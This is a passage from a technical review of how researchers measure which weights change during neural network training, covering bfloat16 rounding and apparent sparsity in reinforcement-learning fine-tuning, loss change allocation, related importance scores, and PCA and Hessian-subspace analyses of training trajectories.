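Most training programs avoid this loss by keeping a second copy of every weight, called the master weight, in a 32-bit format. This format has 23 mantissa bits, which makes the gaps between values 65,536 times smaller. The optimiser adds each update to the master weight, and the program rounds the result to bfloat16 for the next pass through the network. In the example, 19 updates of 0.0001 bring the master weight from 0.75 to 0.7519 while the bfloat16 copy stays at 0.75. The twentieth update takes the master weight past the halfway point, so the copy rounds up to 0.7539.

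Real updates in reinforcement learning are much smaller. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.000003, which is roughly the size of one Adam step. For a weight of 0.01, half the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values is about 0.00003, so crossing it takes about ten steps in the same direction, or on the order of a hundred if the steps are random. They found that about 99% of the bfloat16 copies of the weights stayed the same at each step, although about 99% of the gradient entries were nonzero.

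The saved checkpoints of the PRIME run cannot reveal movements smaller than half the gap between neighbouring representable values. This weakens Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion from those checkpoints that training never touched about 70% of the weights.

In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined both copies while training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. On average, an update left only 0.54% of the master weights unchanged, but 99.39% of the bfloat16 copies. They also rounded the weights to other formats. In a 16-bit format with ten mantissa bits instead of bfloat16's seven, 97.57% were unchanged, and in an 8-bit format, 99.93% were. The same training can therefore appear to change almost all of the weights or almost none of them, depending on the format.

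Some programs save memory by not keeping master weights, so rounding permanently discards small updates. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) studied this case in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*. They conjecture that the share of weights that move at each step grows in proportion to the learning rate, and their measurements of the loss reduction that survives rounding support this. Rounding also changed how the best learning rate depended on the number of layers being trained, so in this case it affects the learning itself as well as which weights appear to change. One remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the stored value is correct on average. It would store 0.7501 as 0.7539 about 2.6% of the time and as 0.75 otherwise.

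The sparsity is real in one sense, whichever method a program uses, because the network computes with the bfloat16 values. A weight whose stored value hasn't changed plays the same part in the computation as before. But the unchanged value isn't evidence that the weight didn't need to change during training.

### One update and a whole run

Miahi and Belilovsky's figure of 99% comes from comparing weights one step apart, while Mukherjee and colleagues' figure of 70% comes from comparing the start of training with its end. If each update changed a new random 1% of the weights, only about 2% would remain unchanged after 400 updates. In practice, far more weights keep their stored values, so updates must repeatedly change the same weights or reverse earlier changes.

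Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update they recorded, about three-quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier one, compared with around 6% if weights were chosen at random. They describe these weights as a persistent "hot" subspace. Rounding alone would produce something similar, because the gaps between representable values are smallest near zero, so the weights there can change at almost every step. A weight's rounded copy can also switch back and forth between two values when the master weight is near the halfway point between them.

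Longer training usually leaves fewer weights unchanged. In the PRIME run, the unchanged share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at around 80%. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a gradual fall across checkpoints of two smaller models.

### "The Path Not Taken"

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) pointed out that a fixed tolerance does not suit a number format in which the gaps between stored values vary. For weights below about 0.002, the gap is smaller than 0.00001, the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used, so a weight can move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged. Their appendix reports that tightening the tolerance to 0.00000001 lowered the unchanged share from 80.8% to 52.5% for a model trained with the algorithm PPO, and from 96.0% to 71.8% for the model with the highest sparsity. It made almost no difference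 for DeepSeekMath.

Zhu and colleagues instead used a relative test, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values were within 0.1% of each other. Two different bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so this amounts to checking that the stored bits are identical. For DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion weights, they found 53.8% unchanged, while Wu and colleagues later found 77.4% for the same model using the fixed tolerance. Across all the models Zhu and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

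The difference therefore remained under a better test, but Zhu and colleagues regard the sparsity as a surface effect. In their account, reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour only a little at each step, the structure of the pretrained weights steers the small updates towards certain weights, and bfloat16 rounding hides the movement elsewhere. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, as expected if rounding had hidden small movements.

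Their main evidence for steering is where the changes occur. They compared five models trained from the same starting weights on different data or with different algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, on average 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% if the two sets were independent. The changes also formed stripes along the rows or columns of the attention matrices.

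They then looked at principal weights, which they found by approximating each weight matrix using only its few strongest directions and picking the positions with the largest entries in the approximation. Compared with chance, the updates fell less often on these positions and more often on weights close to zero.

For a causal test, they rotated or reordered parts of the attention matrices in two layers without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the overlap with another run's changes dropped to chance, but it stayed high in the other layers. They concluded that the arrangement of the pretrained weights determines where changes appear.

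### How much rounding explains

Rounding may explain more of the sparsity than Zhu and colleagues allow. They argue that it cannot be the only cause, because the training program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which small updates accumulate. That would be a good argument if the updates to each weight mostly pointed in the same direction. If they are random, they largely cancel out, and many weights would never move more than half the gap between neighbouring values in the lower-precision format, so their rounded values would not change.

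A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose that the network learns nothing and every weight follows a random walk, so that after D updates it is typically η√D from its start. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for 320 steps of four updates each, or 1,280 updates in all, at a learning rate of 0.000001, which gives a distance s of about 0.000036. The stored value changes if the movement exceeds |w|/c, with c between 256 and 512. If the starting weights and the movements are both Gaussian and centred on zero, with standard deviations σ and s, then

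share changed = (2/π) · arctan(c · s/σ)

with the angle in radians. Miahi and Belilovsky found that the median weight in several language models has a size of about 0.01, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.015. The formula then gives 35% to 56% changed, or 44% to 65% unchanged. For 3,000 steps of the same kind, it would leave 17% to 31% unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' table has higher figures: 79.7% for a run of their own on an 8-billion-weight model, which may have been shorter, and 36% and 38% for two long runs, whose settings may have been different. Random movement alone could therefore hide much of the change, though apparently less than bfloat16 hid in these runs. Updates that partly cancel one another, as Wilam found in pretraining, would hide more.

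Under the same assumptions, separate runs should change many of the same weights, because they start with the same small weights. For two runs that each change 37% of the weights, the expected overlap is about 63%, and Mukherjee and colleagues observed 60%. For the runs that differed in seed, data and algorithm, the expected overlap is about 75%, well above the observed 59%. For the query matrix that Zhu and colleagues examined, it is about 55%, slightly below the observed 58%. None of these overlaps gives much reason to think that the runs found a shared subnetwork.

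Wu and colleagues measured how the weights of separately trained reinforcement-learning models differed from those of a common starting model. They compared these differences layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal, meaning that the changes in one model were almost unrelated to those in the other. They attribute this to different runs finding different shortcuts, but independent noise would also produce nearly orthogonal changes.

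Rounding would also make updates avoid principal weights, at least in part, because these weights tend to be large and so have wide gaps between representable values. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, its overlap with the updates fell further. This doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because only larger weights were left in the set. The rotation experiment doesn't distinguish them either. Rotating a matrix changes which of its entries are small, so the overlap would have collapsed even if rounding alone decided where changes appeared.

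The calculation shows only that sparsity, overlap and a concentration of changes in small weights are weak evidence of selective learning. It does not show that the movement was random. The models improved, so some of the movement must have been useful, and the nearly straight weight trajectories in Wang and colleagues' work suggest that random motion describes some runs poorly.

Other findings are harder to explain by rounding. Rounding would produce the stripes only if whole rows or columns contained unusually small weights or moved unusually far. Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning barely rotated the strongest directions of the weight matrices, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. This comparison doesn't depend on counting changed weights, though any training that moves the weights less will tend to rotate these directions less.

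They also trained a 1.5-billion-weight model while updating only some of its weights. After 320 steps, training the principal half gave an average score of 53.8 on four mathematics tests, compared with 55.4 for the other half and 57.4 for all the weights. This is better evidence than a map of changes because it measures performance. But updates to large weights reach the bfloat16 copy less often, so rounding could have slowed the principal half. On the present evidence, rounding and low learning rates probably explain most of the sparsity, and the structure of the pretrained weights may add a smaller effect.

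### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning usually changes far more stored values than reinforcement learning does, but this may be due to its higher learning rates rather than the type of training. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, reinforcement learning typically needs lower rates because larger ones make it unstable, as rates above about 0.000005 did in their GRPO experiments. The random-walk formula predicts that 1,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning at a rate of 0.00001 would leave only 6% to 12% of the weights unchanged, close to what Mukherjee and colleagues observed. A fair comparison would use the same learning rate, number of steps and number format for both, but comparisons of published models rarely do.

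Exceptions also occur in both directions. Wu and colleagues list a supervised model that left 60.4% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement-learning model that left only 46.5% unchanged, both measured with the fixed tolerance.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how familiar the training data is to the model. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour made almost no difference (69.8% of weights were unchanged with it and 68.8% without). They suggest that familiar data calls for smaller changes. Under Adam, smaller gradients do not by themselves produce smaller steps, so the effect would have to come mainly from gradients that cancel out more often. The data may well matter,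 but the published models in this comparison could also have differed in learning rate and length of training.

### Checks before calling an update sparse

The simplest precaution is to confirm that both checkpoints use the same number format, then compare their stored bits instead of using a fixed tolerance. If someone has converted one checkpoint from 32 to 16 bits, the other needs the same conversion. Any reported percentage of changed weights should come with the number format, the number of steps between the checkpoints and the learning rate.

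If the master weights are available, the researcher should also examine them. Counting the unchanged ones is not very informative, because almost all master weights change, but the distribution of the changes shows whether a few weights moved much further than the rest. If only bfloat16 files exist, the researcher cannot tell whether the weights that appear unchanged actually stayed the same during training.

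It also helps to measure how much sparsity rounding produces without any selection of weights. If master weights are available, one can shuffle the net changes within each matrix, add them to the starting weights and round the result to bfloat16. This keeps the sizes of the changes but breaks any link between a change and its weight. If the shuffled version has about as many unchanged weights as the real one, the sparsity is not evidence that training selectively changed particular weights. Two such shuffles also give a better baseline for the overlap between runs than two random sets do.

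Any claim about which weights change should rest on comparisons between weights of similar size. All weights between 0.0078 and 0.0156, for example, have the same gap between neighbouring values in bfloat16. If principal weights in that range still change less often than others in the same matrix, the gap cannot be the reason.

If the budget allows a second run, training and storing everything in 32 bits is more informative than raising the learning rate, which also changes what the model learns. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, Shenfeld and colleagues had already found in 2025 that the sparsity disappears under 32-bit training. Almost none of the weights in such a run will have stayed exactly the same, so researchers again have to rank them by some measure of change or importance.

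## Ranking weights by their effect on the loss

When nearly every weight has changed, the distance each one moved is a poor guide to what its movement achieved. Suppose that a model has two weights, a and b, and that its loss is

loss = ½ · (100a² + b²)

Training takes a from 0.1 to 0 and b from 1 to 0, so the loss falls from ½ · (1 + 1) = 1 to 0. Half of that fall comes from the term with a and half from the term with b, although b moved ten times as far. The loss is much steeper in a, with a starting gradient of 10 compared with 1 for b. Ranking the weights by distance moved would put b first, and a strict cut-off would leave out a, even though its term accounts for half of the fall in the loss.

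The split is easy to see here because the loss is a sum of separate terms. But in a neural network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Loss Change Allocation, a way of dividing up the fall in loss that still works in this case.

### Loss Change Allocation

Over a very short stretch of training, the loss changes by each weight's gradient times its movement, summed over all the weights. Adding up these stretches gives a path integral along the route that the weights took:

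L(end) − L(start) = ∫ (g₁ dw₁ + g₂ dw₂ + …)

This is exact, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so each weight gets its own share:

credit of weight i = −∫ gᵢ dwᵢ

The minus sign makes the credit positive when the movement lowered the loss. Lan and colleagues leave it out, so helpful weights have negative values in their plots. The credits of all the weights add up to the total fall in loss. Researchers can also add them up over a layer or any part of the run. For a, the gradient is 100a, and integrating it from 0.1 to 0 gives a credit of 50 · 0.1² = 0.5.

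Credit avoids several problems with distance. A weight that has no effect on the loss and moves only because of weight decay gets zero credit. If Adam moves two weights equally far, the one with the larger gradient gets more credit. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the credits for a given trajectory, because if a weight's movements grow, its gradient shrinks by the same factor.

The gradient has to be that of the loss whose fall the researcher wants to explain. Lan and colleagues used the loss on the whole training set, not the test set, because they wanted to study training separately from generalisation. Reusing the minibatch gradient that produced each step would take much less computation, but it would overstate the credit. In plain SGD a step is −ηg, so the credit would be ηg², which is never negative, and no weight would ever appear to raise the loss. If the true gradient is G and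 the minibatch adds random noise with standard deviation s, the average credit is η(G² + s²) when it should be about ηG². If the noise is ten times as large as the true gradient, the average credit is about 101 times the correct value.

### Why each step needs several gradients

The simplest approximation multiplies the gradient at the start of each step by the weight's movement during that step. If a went from 0.1 to 0 in one step, this would give it a credit of 10 · 0.1 = 1.0 instead of 0.5, because the gradient shrinks to zero as a moves. The credit of b would also double, to 1.0, and the two would add up to twice the actual fall in the loss. Splitting the movement into ten equal steps reduces each estimate to 0.55.

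Larger steps can make the ranking wrong. With a learning rate of 0.02, the first step of gradient descent takes a from 0.1 to −0.1 and b from 1 to 0.98. The loss is the same at a = −0.1 as at a = 0.1, so the change in a contributes nothing and the fall of 0.02 in the loss is all due to b. But the first-order estimate attributes a fall of 2.0 to a and 0.02 to b.

Lan and colleagues therefore calculated the gradient at the start, middle and end of each step and averaged the three with weights of 1, 4 and 1 (Simpson's rule). When a changes from 0.1 to 0, the average is (10 + 4 · 5 + 0)/6 = 5, which gives the correct credit of 0.5. Where the error was still too large, they divided the step further. In a real network, a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, the first-order method overestimated the total fall in loss by about 1,190%, while the finer method was off by 0.03%.

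This accuracy takes a lot of computation. The ResNet had only 273,066 weights, but the extra gradients took 18 to 20 seconds per training step on one graphics card, or 25 to 28 hours for the 5,000 steps. Storing the credits took 1.2 megabytes per step, about 6 gigabytes in all. For a language model that reads its training text about once, computing a single gradient over all of that text would take roughly as much computation as the entire training run.

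Calculating credit on a fixed sample of examples reduces computation, and the credits still add up exactly to the change in loss on that sample. Integrating along straight lines between saved checkpoints also reduces computation. The total stays the same because it depends only on the endpoints, but the split between weights may differ from the one along the real path.

### What the small image networks showed

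Lan and colleagues computed a credit for every weight at every step in several small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the ResNet trained with SGD, an average of 50.66% of the weights with non-zero credit helped to lower the loss at each step, and the rest raised it. Across all their networks and optimisers, the figure ranged from about 50% to 58%. It was barely above half even when the loss was falling fastest.

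Minibatch noise could produce a figure this close to half. If a weight's true gradient is one sixtieth the size of the noise, a small step of plain SGD moves it in the right direction about 50.7% of the time. In a network with 273,066 weights, about 3,600 more weights would then help than hurt, and their small gains would add up over thousands of steps. Consistent with this, increasing the minibatch to 5,000 images, a tenth of the training data, raised the share of weights that helped to 56.2%.

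Most weights lowered the loss in about half of the steps and raised it in the other half. In the ResNet, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. Plots showed some weights swinging back and forth across a low point in the loss, which fell as they approached that point and rose as they moved past it. Such a weight can still have a large total credit if it lowers the loss more in the good steps than it raises it in the bad ones.

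Credit was also very unevenly distributed, with the largest credits contributing about three times as much as a Gaussian distribution would predict. A Gaussian is too low a baseline, though, because each credit is a gradient times a movement. If both were independent Gaussian noise centred on zero, the top 10% of the products would hold about 39% of the total absolute value, compared with 26% for a Gaussian. The kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, would be 9 instead of 3. Lan and colleagues measured an average kurtosis of 2,141, so noise of this kind doesn't explain the result, although differences in scale between layers could account for part of it.

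Lan and colleagues also found that some whole layers raised the loss on balance. In ten runs of the ResNet with SGD, the first and last layers consistently did so, while every other layer lowered it. Minibatch noise does not explain this well, because the minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average. They suggested that the last layer lagged behind the others. The slope that one weight moves along depends on all the other weights. If a layer lags, its weights may move up a steep slope, and changes elsewhere may flatten that slope before they move back down, so the loss falls by less than it rose.

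To test this, they changed the momentum of the last layer. Momentum carries past gradients into the current step, and at the usual setting of 0.9 the information in each step is on average nine steps old. They reduced this delay to zero, one step at a time, for the last layer only. The layer's total credit rose almost in a straight line, from negative to clearly positive, while neighbouring layers did worse and eventually raised the loss. This is good evidence for the lag, at least in this network. It also means that a layer's credit depends on how quickly it reacts compared with the other layers.

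Freezing a layer that has negative credit doesn't always improve the network. Freezing the ResNet's last layer at its random starting weights improved the final loss, but freezing the first layer did not, because the nearby layers then reduced the loss by less. In another network, AllCNN, the last layer also raised the loss on balance, but freezing it made the final result worse.

### Translation and language models

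In *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) reduced the computation enough to use the method on translation models, with training taking only twice as long as usual. At each step they calculated the gradient on a different minibatch from the one used to update the weights, and they averaged the credits over 15 steps. The new gradient is still noisy, but its noise is unrelated to the step, so it avoids the systematic overstatement that comes from reusing the gradient that produced the update.

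To check the approximation, they trained on 10,000 sentences and ranked the model's main parts by credit, once with sampling and once with the full data. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.905. This agreement doesn't show that sampling can rank individual weights, whose credits are much noisier than those of whole layers. The method also used the first-order formula, which had produced large errors in the image networks.

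The word embeddings, the tables of weights that represent each word, contributed little to the fall in loss, and most of that contribution came from frequent words. However, the method averages the contribution over the weights in each part, so a large table that training rarely updates will have a low average even if its total contribution is substantial. In the decoder, which writes the translation, later layers contributed more. The results for the encoder, which reads the source sentence, are less clear. Its last layer contributed most according to the introduction, but its first layer did according to the conclusion. In the results section, both contributed more than the layers in between.

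More recent work has applied loss credit to larger language models. *ExPLAIND* (2025) gives an exact decomposition for AdamW that divides changes in a model's predictions among training examples as well as weights. It also takes a lot of computing time, about 20 hours for two small models on an H200, a large data-centre chip. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The paper studied sequences that a model had memorised, meaning it could reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly after reading the first 32.

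The Pythia checkpoints don't include Adam's running averages, so Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each checkpoint, adding the sequences they were studying to the batch. They left out the average of past gradients and estimated the average of squared gradients. Their credits therefore describe the effects of these simulated updates rather than those of the original training updates.

They split the effect of an update on a sequence's loss into three factors: how far the update moves the weights, how sensitive the loss is to movement, and how well the two directions align. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same split for the overall loss:

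change in loss ≈ size of update · size of gradient · cosine of the angle between them

Distance is only the first factor, and alone it would have been misleading in Pythia-1B. Memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data produced the smallest updates on average, but those updates were much better aligned with lowering the loss on the same sequence. Their cosine was 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.18 for sequences that the model did not memorise.

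Eichin and colleagues then ranked individual weights by how much they lowered the loss on the memorised sequences and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. At first, input embeddings dominated the ranking. Zeroing them damaged the model's general performance as fast as it removed the memorised text, so they concluded that the high scores were an artefact of training and restricted the ranking to weights inside the network. In Pythia-1B, zeroing 0.02% of the weights, chosen using scores from the first 2,000 steps, nearly eliminated exact recall. With scores from later in training, a tenth as many weights were enough. The smaller interventions changed the loss on other sequences by less than 0.1.

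This is fairly strong evidence that the restricted ranking found weights that recall depends on. But setting a weight to zero also removes its random starting value and anything it had learned from other text, so the experiment doesn't establish that the credited changes alone carry the memorised text. The failure with the embeddings is another reason not to treat high credit as proof that a weight is important.

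### Synaptic intelligence, movement pruning and Fisher information

Several other scores also use gradients but measure different things. The table shows them for the two-weight example, assuming plain gradient descent with very small steps and a learning rate of η.

| Score | Formula for one weight | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net change, ignoring sign | w(T) − w(0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Loss credit | −∫ g dw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
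| Synaptic intelligence, with ξ = 0 | credit / (net change² + ξ) | 50 | 0.5 |
| Movement pruning | −Σ g · w | −0.005/η | −0.5/η |
| Fisher information | average of (slope of log probability)² | 100 | 1 |

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, wanted to stop networks from forgetting old tasks when they learn new ones. Their score divides a weight's credit by the square of its net change plus a small constant ξ, which prevents division by zero. During later tasks, a penalty holds high-scoring weights near their old values. The score is high for weights that lowered the loss a lot while moving little, so it often reverses a ranking by distance. In the example, if ξ is negligible, the score equals half the curvature of the loss, and weight a scores 100 times higher than weight b. With ξ = 0.1, as in one of their experiments, weight a would score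 only ten times higher.

Zenke and colleagues used the minibatch gradients from training to save computation, and they acknowledged that this typically overestimates the credit. When noise dominates, the sum mostly measures the squared gradients, so it resembles Fisher information. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) examines this bias and its relation to Fisher information in detail. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) still includes the score among its methods.

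Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, used a score to decide which weights to remove while fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018. It adds up −g · w over training and is positive for weights that move away from zero. Although the formula contains the gradient, the score is closer to a measure of distance than to loss credit. In plain gradient descent, −g equals the weight's movement divided by η, so with small steps and no weights removed the sum comes to

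(w(T)² − w(0)²) / 2η

A weight that goes from 1.0 to 1.1 therefore scores 21 times higher than one that goes from 0 to 0.1, regardless of how either change affected the loss. Both a and b have negative scores because they shrink to zero. These scores make sense for pruning, since removing a weight that is already zero has no effect, but they would poorly describe how the model learned.

The score worked well when Sanh and colleagues used it to remove most of the encoder's weights. With 3% left, movement pruning reached 76.3 on a question-answering test, compared with 54.5 for keeping the largest weights and 88.1 for the full model. Keeping the largest weights worked better when more than 70% remained.

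Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to a weight at one moment. It is the squared slope of the log probability, averaged over answers drawn from the model's own predictions. The values in the table are for a model that predicts two numbers, 10a and b, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, when both true values are 0. The calculation does not use movement, so a weight that never moved can have the highest Fisher information in the network. This is often useful to know about a fine-tuned model, but it does not show what fine-tuning changed.

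A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses the correct answers from the data instead of answers drawn from the model. In the example, this gives zero for both weights at the end of training because the gradients have vanished. Fisher information also depends on how the weights are scaled. Lan and colleagues point out that doubling the weights of one ReLU layer and halving those of the next changes the Fisher information without changing the loss.

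### What credit depends on

Two runs can have the same starting and final weights but different credits. Suppose a two-layer network has one weight in each layer, u and v, and its loss is (1 − uv)². Both weights go from 0 to 1, so the loss falls from 1 to 0. If u moves first, its gradient stays zero because v is still 0, and v gets all the credit when it moves later. If v moves first, u gets all the credit, and if they move together, each gets half. In all three cases both weights move equally far and the final loss depends on both, so a weight with no credit may have made another weight's contribution possible.

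Credit also depends on the coordinates. Turning the axes by 45 degrees describes the two-weight model by p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2 instead of a and b. If the weights move in a straight line from their starting values to zero, a and b each have a credit of 0.5, but p has a credit of about 3.0 and q about −2.0, even though the movement and the fall in loss are the same. The claim that half of the weights hurt at any step therefore depends on treating single weights as the units of learning.

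Units other than single weights may work better. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small language model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the output digits by how the loss on each had fallen. They looked for a group of digits that required carrying a 1. When credit was calculated for single weights, 79% of the purest group required carrying, compared with 97% when it was calculated along directions in which many weights move together.

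Finally, credit measures a weight's effect on the loss for a particular set of examples, which is not the same as its effect on a capability. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.41 but leaves the model's top choice unchanged. With two possible answers, raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the loss by only 0.04 but turns a wrong answer into a right one. Choosing examples that test one skill helps, as does calculating credit only over the period when that skill appeared, but even then the loss does not directly measure performance. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a reward for the model's outputs instead of the loss to find which weight differences between two checkpoints account for a change in behaviour, but it relies on learned masks, not credit.

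## Following directions of movement instead of single weights

Suppose that one weight moves by 0.5 during training while 10,000 others each move by 0.01. A ranking of single weights puts the one weight first, and a strict cut-off leaves out all the others. But the distance a group of weights moves is the square root of the sum of their squared movements, so the 10,000 together move √(10,000 · 0.01²) = 1, twice as far as the one weight.

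The effect of many small weight movements depends on their pattern. Suppose that 10,000 weights connect 100 inputs to 100 neurons, and that every input is 1. If every weight rises by 0.01, each neuron's weighted sum rises by 1, whereas moving a single weight by 0.5 changes only one neuron's sum, by 0.5. If the 10,000 small movements had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel, and each sum would change by only about 0.1. Each weight moves the same distance whether the signs are equal or random, so ranking single weights by distance cannot distinguish the two cases. Describing the movement by its directions can distinguish them, because a direction is a fixed pattern in which many weights move together.

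### Finding directions in a training record

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the weights varied most over a run. It starts from a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per weight, and subtracts each column's average. The first principal component is the direction, written as a vector of length 1, along which the checkpoints are most spread out. The second is the direction at right angles to the first with the largest remaining spread, and so on.

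If two weights have the values (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8) at three checkpoints, their average is (3, 4) and the deviations from it are (−3, −4), (0, 0) and (3, 4). All three deviations lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8), at positions −5, 0 and 5, so one principal component accounts for all the variance. For a real training run, researchers usually plot each checkpoint's position along the first two components to show the path that training took.

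PCA is practical even for large models, because it can work from the dot products between checkpoints. For 19 checkpoints of a model with 1.4 billion weights, it needs a 19-by-19 matrix instead of one with about 2 · 10^18 entries. However, 19 checkpoints can differ in at most 18 directions, so a short record looks fairly simple however complicated the training was.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds directions within a single weight matrix. If D is the matrix's weight difference, the decomposition is

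D = σ₁ · u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ · u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of inputs and each u is a pattern of outputs, both of length 1. The singular value σ is how strongly the change in weights turns v into u. The squares of the singular values add up to the squared movement of the whole matrix, and the number of non-zero terms is the rank. In the 100-by-100 example, the matrix with every entry equal to 0.01 has a single term, with σ = 1. If the entries had random signs, the matrix would have about 100 terms and the largest σ would be about 0.2.

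PCA of a trajectory and SVD of a weight difference measure different things. Wang and colleagues found that weights follow nearly straight lines during reinforcement learning. If every weight moved in a straight line at a steady pace, one principal component would explain all the variance, but each matrix's weight difference could still have full rank.

### Why random movement looks simple

In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) trained a small image classifier on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. They applied PCA to the 2,500 weights between those layers over ten epochs late in training, when the loss was falling only slowly. The first component held much more variance than any other, and components 2 to 35 held more than 90% of the remaining variance.

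It would be natural to conclude that learning takes place in a few dozen dimensions. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk produces the same kind of result. In their model, the weights take independent random steps and learn nothing. If the walk is long and the number of weights is much larger than the number of steps, component k holds this share of the variance:

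share = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore holds 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%.

This happens because the weights are the running sum of all the steps. Random steps contain slow and fast variation in equal amounts, but when the steps are added up, slow variation accumulates while fast variation largely cancels out. A wave that completes k half-cycles over the run has an amplitude proportional to 1/k, and so a variance proportional to 1/k². In very high dimensions, independent steps are almost at right angles to one another, which keeps the waves separate, so each one becomes a principal component. The factor 6/π² makes the shares of variance add up to 1.

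The same result explains the smooth curves in many plots of training. A random walk of n steps follows cos(πkt/n) along component k, where t is the step number. Plotting one such cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve, which is a parabola for the first two components because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A random walk can therefore produce a smooth arch in a PCA plot that might be read as a network heading towards a solution and then turning.

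Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their theory with two real models. One was ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They compressed its weights to 30,000 random combinations to make PCA feasible. The resulting plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance, particularly near the end of training. They interpreted this as a random walk with drift, meaning steady movement in one direction. The other model, a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, at first moved in a more directed way than a random walk. By the middle of training, its movement resembled a random walk with a force pulling it back toward a minimum.

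Feng and Tu also found drift in the first component and random walks in the others. Once PCA has separated out the drift, the next 34 components should contain about 98% of a random walk's remaining variance. Feng and Tu found just over 90%, so their result is not evidence that learning is confined to a few dimensions. If anything, the movement was less concentrated than in the simplest random walk.

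Their first component is more informative because they tested what it does. Moving a trained network along it increased the gap between the score for the correct class and the scores for the others, which lowers the cross-entropy loss even for images the network already classifies correctly. The drift therefore seems to have made the network more confident. The test is much better evidence for this than the component's share of the variance.

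As a control for other PCA plots, a researcher can randomly flip the sign of each recorded step, add the steps up again and repeat the analysis. This keeps the size of every step, including any decline caused by the learning-rate schedule, but removes persistent drift. If the arch still appears, it is not evidence about learning.

### Does gradient descent happen in a tiny subspace?

Some researchers have studied the direction of the gradient instead of where the weights went. They compare it with the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvector is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along it. In a classifier with k classes, the loss usually curves much more sharply along about k of these directions than along the rest. Researchers call the space spanned by these sharper directions the dominant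 subspace, and all the directions at right angles to it the bulk.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient moves almost entirely into the dominant subspace soon after training starts. This held for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all with ten classes. The subspace changed little after about the first 100 steps, so they argued that learning may happen mostly within it. To a first approximation, a small step lowers the loss by η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If nearly all of that length lies in ten directions, moving only in those directions should work almost as well.

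Six years later, an experiment contradicted this argument. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, trained three small networks on reduced versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a text-classification dataset. Once an average of at least 95% of the gradient's length lay in the dominant subspace, they continued training in two ways. Dom-SGD kept only the part of each update inside the dominant subspace, and Bulk-SGD kept only the rest. They recalculated the subspace at every step.

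With Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Bulk-SGD discarded most of every update, yet its loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training. The networks still had plenty to learn at the time of the switch. The CIFAR-10 network, for example, classified only about 53% of its training images correctly at that point.

The gradient had pointed into the dominant subspace mainly because of minibatch noise. The alignment disappeared almost at once when Song and colleagues switched to the gradient over all the training data, and it returned when they switched back to minibatches. At large learning rates, full-data gradient descent showed the same alignment because it overshot in the steep directions. The dominant part of its updates again did not help training. Projecting Adam's updates onto the dominant subspace also stopped the loss from falling.

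### What happens in the steep directions

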